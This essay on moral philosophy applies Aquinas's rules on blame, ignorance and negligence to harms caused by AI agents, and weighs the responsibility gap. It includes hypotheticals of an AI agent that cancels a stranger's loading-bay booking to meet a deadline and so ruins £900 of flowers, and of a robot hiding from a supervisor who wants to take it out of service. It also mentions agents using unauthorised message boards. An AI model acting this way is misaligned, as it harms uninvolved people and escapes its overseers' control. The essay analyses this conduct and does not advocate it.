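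Hernandez Sanchez considers complex systems that are completely out of human control, a case he calls extreme but possible. He declines to debate whether they are agents or can decide anything, but says that their speed and complexity may let them function "on their own". This describes a system that keeps running without people more than one that opposes them. He recommends that people strongly regulate or completely remove AI systems that become an obstacle. In recommending removal, he assumes that the system will not obstruct it. For example, a supervisor has to be able to reach a robot to take it out of service.

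## Who answers for what the instrument does

A supervisor who finds her robot hiding behind a rack may be angry with it, but by Aquinas's standards she cannot blame it. In the *Summa* article *Whether a human action deserves praise or blame* (CCEL), he distinguishes blame from evil and sin. Evil is the lack of something due, and sin, in the wide sense he uses here, is any action that misses its end, so natural things can sin too. Blame is narrower because it attributes the badness of an action to someone, which makes sense only if the action was in his power. People have that power through the will. Nature fixes what a natural thing does, so its action can be faulty but not blameworthy.

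Aquinas does not blame animals either. In New Advent's *The voluntary and the involuntary*, he allows that they act voluntarily in a weak sense, as when a dog sees a bone and runs to it. But the dog does not think of the bone as an end or compare ways of getting it. Praise and blame require full voluntary action, in which someone can deliberate about an end and then pursue it or not. A system without a mind cannot do this, since it lacks even the awareness a dog has of a bone.

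David Danks and Mike Kirby draw a different lesson from medieval thought in The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*. They imagine a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian. Its developers supply something like an intellect, which limits what the taxi can do, and within those limits it seems to have a "will" that selects a response. Danks and Kirby hold the developers responsible if they specified how the taxi should behave at crossings, and the taxi responsible if the crossing was painted unusually and it selected an option nobody expected. Aquinas could not accept this, because for him will is a desire that follows understanding, not whatever the instructions leave open. The proposal would also let developers reduce their responsibility by specifying less. The two say they do not fully agree on what should follow from calling the taxi responsible.

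The user does not answer for everything the instrument does. An objector in *Of Goodness And Malice In External Human Actions* argues that a servant is his master's instrument, so the servant's action is the master's. Aquinas replies that it is the master's only so far as it comes from his command. If a man sends his servant to buy bread and the servant steals it, the theft is the servant's own. But if a mindless agent steals something on an errand, the theft can't be its own, because it has no will. Either nobody is to blame, or someone is to blame for something other than commanding the theft. Aquinas had rules for such cases, since thirteenth-century people also lived among things that did harm without a will, such as ships, arrows and oxen.

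### Ships, arrows and an ox

Aquinas begins with harm that follows from doing nothing. When a ship sinks because the helmsman stopped steering, Aquinas holds him responsible only if he was able to steer and had a duty to, having been entrusted with the helm. Without both conditions, he is not responsible, even though his absence may explain the sinking.

He then asks which kinds of ignorance excuse, and sorts them by their relation to the will:

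- *Antecedent* ignorance comes before the will and is not itself voluntary. A man takes proper precautions, shoots an arrow and kills a passer-by he had no way of knowing about. This excuses him completely.
- *Consequent* ignorance is itself voluntary. Someone may want not to know, so as to have an excuse, or may not take the trouble to learn what he can and ought to know. Neither excuses him, though Aquinas grants that the act is involuntary in one respect, since he would not have done it if he had known.
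- *Concomitant* ignorance makes no difference to what the person would have done. A hunter who wants his enemy dead shoots at a stag and finds that he has killed the enemy. Aquinas says that he did not will this killing, but that it was not against his will either.

What a person ought to know depends on his position. In *Of The Causes Of Sin, In Particular*, Aquinas says that people are not generally bound to know geometrical theorems or particular chance facts, and that nobody sins by not knowing what he cannot know.

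Foreseen harm makes an action worse, because a man who sees that it will follow and carries on has a more disordered will. Unforeseen harm also makes it worse if it follows from the nature of the action and in most cases, but not if it follows by accident and seldom. In CCEL's *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?*, a man on his way to commit fornication takes a short cut through a field, knowing that he will damage the crops but not wanting to. The more he tramples, the worse his action is, because his readiness to do the damage shows how set he is on his purpose.

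One objection that Aquinas considers cites a law in Exodus about an ox that habitually gored. If the owner had been warned but did not shut the ox in, he was to die if it killed someone. The objector argues that the owner would have lived if the ox had killed nobody, so the outcome must have increased his guilt. Aquinas answers that such a death follows from the nature of the cause, and that the law supposes the owner foresaw it.

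The last case is killing by chance, in *Of Murder*. What happens purely by chance is not voluntary, so it is not a sin. But someone who fails to remove a danger that he ought to remove is, in a sense, guilty of voluntary homicide. Aquinas says this happens when a man is occupied with something unlawful or does not take enough care. He says that Lamech, who in Jewish tradition killed a man he mistook for a wild beast, did not take enough care.

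Under the rule about consequences, a rare accident does not make an action worse, yet a careless man is still guilty when a rare accident kills someone. These claims are consistent if he is guilty because of his earlier neglect, which was in his power even though the accident was not.

### The florist's loading slot

Suppose the shops and couriers in a town share a loading bay and book it through a website. Any member can cancel any booking but is expected to ring the other member first. One courier firm uses an AI agent rented from a developer. At five in the afternoon a dispatcher types, "Get the hospital order there by eight tomorrow." The agent finds that a florist has the seven o'clock slot, cancels her booking and takes the slot. Her van cannot unload, and £900 worth of wedding flowers wilt in the heat. She has no dealings with the firm or the developer, and nobody involved meant to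 harm her, so her loss is beside their intention.

Responsibility depends on what the developer and the firm each knew. Suppose first that the developer's testers had watched the agent cancel strangers' bookings to meet deadlines, and the developer released it without disclosing this because customers like punctual deliveries. As in the case of the short cut through the crops, the developer foresaw the harm and went ahead. The firm has an excuse if it had no means of finding out.

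If the developer clearly warned the firm and the firm connected the agent to the website anyway, the firm is like the person who knowingly tramples the crops. The developer may still be responsible, because it could have corrected the fault. Whether it should have depends on how serious the harm was and how many customers were likely to ignore the warning.

A manager at the firm might instead have suspected trouble and cancelled the trial run so that he could later say, truthfully, that he never knew. Aquinas calls this affected ignorance, and it does not excuse him. More probably, the firm gave the agent an account that could cancel other people's bookings, and nobody thought about how the agent might use it. This is negligence, and the people at the firm are still to blame, even though they would have stopped if they had known.

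Nobody expects the dispatcher to know how the developer trained the model, any more than Aquinas expects a ploughman to know geometry. But she does know that members ring each other before cancelling. If she saw the agent cancel a butcher's slot last week and kept quiet, she is like the owner who had been warned about his ox. If she has a grudge against the florist and is delighted to hear of the loss, her ignorance is concomitant. Aquinas would not say she willed the loss, though he would think badly of the grudge.

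Now suppose the firm and the dispatcher had been careful. The firm arranged for an account that could change only its own bookings, and tested the agent thoroughly. That night the website's owner made a mistake in an update, and the account gained powers nobody at the firm knew about. The firm is like the archer who took proper precautions, so neither it nor the dispatcher is to blame for the flowers.

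Aquinas's other condition, that the occupation be lawful, is harsher. If the firm had sent the agent to copy a rival's customer list, and the copying had accidentally wiped out the florist's booking, the firm could not excuse itself by saying it had taken great care. Many readers will think this unfair, since the theft has little to do with the booking.

How much care is enough depends partly on how often the agent fails and how many jobs it is given. Suppose it wrongly cancels a booking once in every 500 jobs. A trial of 100 jobs would reveal no fault about 82 per cent of the time, and the firm might honestly believe the agent was safe. But if the firm then gives it 200 jobs a day, somebody will lose a slot every two or three days on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, the firm would need a trial of about 1,500 jobs. A trial of 100 might be enough for someone who wants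 one delivery arranged, but this firm would give the agent that many jobs in half a day. Once the first complaint arrives, the firm is like an owner who knows that his ox gores, and the length of the trial hardly matters.

A similar question arises about OpenAI, whose agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Aquinas would ask when people at the company found out and whether they ought to have been looking.

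### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that rules of this kind do not cover machines that learn. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But an operator whose brakes fail, although the manual says they will work, can fairly say that he was not in control. Matthias thought the makers and operators of learning machines are in the same position, because they cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. Society must therefore either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

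Later writers have applied the argument to AI agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of what an agent does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the usual practice of blaming the operator cannot work when a machine has no human operator, and warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it has little effect.

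Aquinas did not require complete control for responsibility. A helmsman doesn't control the sea. The owner of an ox cannot predict whom it will gore, but he can and should pen it in. The absence of an operator is no excuse either, since a helmsman is responsible for a shipwreck caused by his failure to steer. So although nobody at the firm could have predicted the cancelled booking, someone may still be to blame for it.

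A defender of the gap can reply that the ox had gored before, so its owner had warning. Training sometimes produces a new kind of disposition, as when a model trained on insecure code began to praise the enslavement of humanity. If no one could have known about the disposition, no one ought to have known, so by Aquinas's own rule the first harm it causes is blameless.

This is right about the particular harm, but the developers did know that their system could surprise them. An archer who cannot see round a bend in the road knows that he cannot see round it, and he can wait or shoot the other way. Since at least 2004, anyone who builds a learning machine has been able to read that such machines surprise their makers. Developers who release a system, or give it an account on somebody else's website, therefore know that it may do something harmful, even if they don't know what it will do.

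Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops a reply of this sort without relying on Aquinas. She accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm happens. But she denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because responsibility traces back to those who decided to delegate the task, including the people who use the system on the ground and those who design and approve it. She distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to them from whether they are to blame for it. They are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

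One of Porter's examples is a care home robot that helps elderly residents to stand. Its developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and it adapts to each resident's preferences. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Aquinas would probably attribute the injury to chance and impute it to nobody. For Porter, it is still attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, and she would then ask whether relieving staff of exhausting work and helping the residents justified the risk. Her account has the advantage that someone must still answer for Tom's injury even if nobody was careless. Aquinas comes closer to her on blame, since a man who shoots arrows across a busy road for amusement is hardly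 taking due care, however closely he watches the road.

Ordinary people do not seem to see the responsibility gap that Matthias described. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants gave an AI system a leading causal role in a harm and still held its developer causally responsible. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They also judged a developer who ignored safety evaluations for profit much like one who never ran any. Aquinas would treat both as voluntary but consider the first worse, because that developer had the results. The two stories also differed in how much agency the AI had, so the comparison does not isolate the developer's conduct, and a survey cannot show who deserves blame.

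Aquinas's rules do move the question of responsibility back to the decision to build, release or connect the system. This is a legitimate move, because he often finds the fault in an earlier choice. When a man stays up late and sleeps through Mass, his staying up makes the omission voluntary. The people at the courier firm were also asleep when the florist lost her slot, but they are responsible if they could and should have foreseen this sort of thing at five o'clock.

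The gap does not close completely. Some harms will remain that careful people doing something permissible could not have prevented, as with the archer and the passer-by, and Aquinas would call these misfortunes. It is harder to say what counts as due care. Archers had long experience of which precautions to take, whereas companies have had AI agents for only a few years and have a commercial interest in setting the standard low. Matthias has come to stress this side of the problem, arguing in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that nobody can close the gap without confronting the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

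### One agent, three principals

So far the developer, the firm and the dispatcher have each answered for what they knew. But each also has some claim to be the agent's principal cause, and it is not obvious that one instrument can have three. Aquinas discusses nearly the reverse case, several instruments under one principal, in CCEL's *Whether several can baptize at the same time?*. An objector argues that several priests should be able to baptise one child, just as many men can haul a ship that one could haul. Aquinas replies that this holds for those who act by their own power, but priests act by Christ's, and one minister should represent the one Christ. If two priests did speak the words and dip the child at exactly the same moment, they would deserve punishment for doing it improperly, but there would be only one baptism, because one Christ would be acting through both.

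The developer, the firm and the dispatcher are more like the men hauling the ship, since each has a purpose and some power of their own. Their purposes can also be nested. The dispatcher wants the parcel at the hospital by eight, the firm wants this so that it keeps its contract, and the developer wants firms to keep renting the agent. A single delivery can serve all three purposes, and each party is then a cause of the whole delivery rather than a third of it.

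*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an agent may be working from several instructions at once, including the user's request and the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instruction. These instructions can serve conflicting purposes. Suppose a firm's system prompt tells the agent to recommend express delivery, and the agent does so when a customer asks for the cheapest way to send a parcel. By Aquinas's rule about servants, the reply is the customer's action so far as it comes from her request and the firm's so far as it comes from the system prompt. The agent cannot serve both where they disagree. On that point she is not its principal, because the firm is using it on her, and the firm is to blame if she pays too much.

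Blame is harder to assign when each instruction is reasonable but the combination does harm. "By eight tomorrow" is a fair request, a rule against missing hospital deliveries is a good one, and developers have sound reasons to train for persistence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility spreading across owners, users and designers, especially when agents set off one another's behaviour. Each of the three could use the helmsman's defence that nobody had entrusted the helm to him. Aquinas's rule would then apply one step earlier, to whoever could and should have decided who was watching the agent. *Agents of Chaos* recommends that builders and deployers state, at the least, what human oversight exists, what it can and cannot achieve, and which failures remain possible. Such a statement would make it much harder for anyone to claim afterwards that oversight was someone else's job.

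Aquinas also considers how several people should make good one wrong, in CCEL's *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken?*. He is writing about theft, but his order would suit the florist's case if the firm and the developer were both at fault. The person who gave the command owes first, then the one who carried it out, and then the others who took part. People whose job is to prevent theft also owe if thieves prosper through their neglect, because they are paid to prevent it. A developer that charges a monthly fee for keeping its agent safe is in much the same position. An agent without a will owes nothing, so the second place in the order is empty. If one of the others repays the victim in full, the rest need not pay her again, though those chiefly responsible must compensate whoever repaid her. The florist could therefore ask the courier firm for her £900 and leave the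 firm to settle with the developer whose fault it was.
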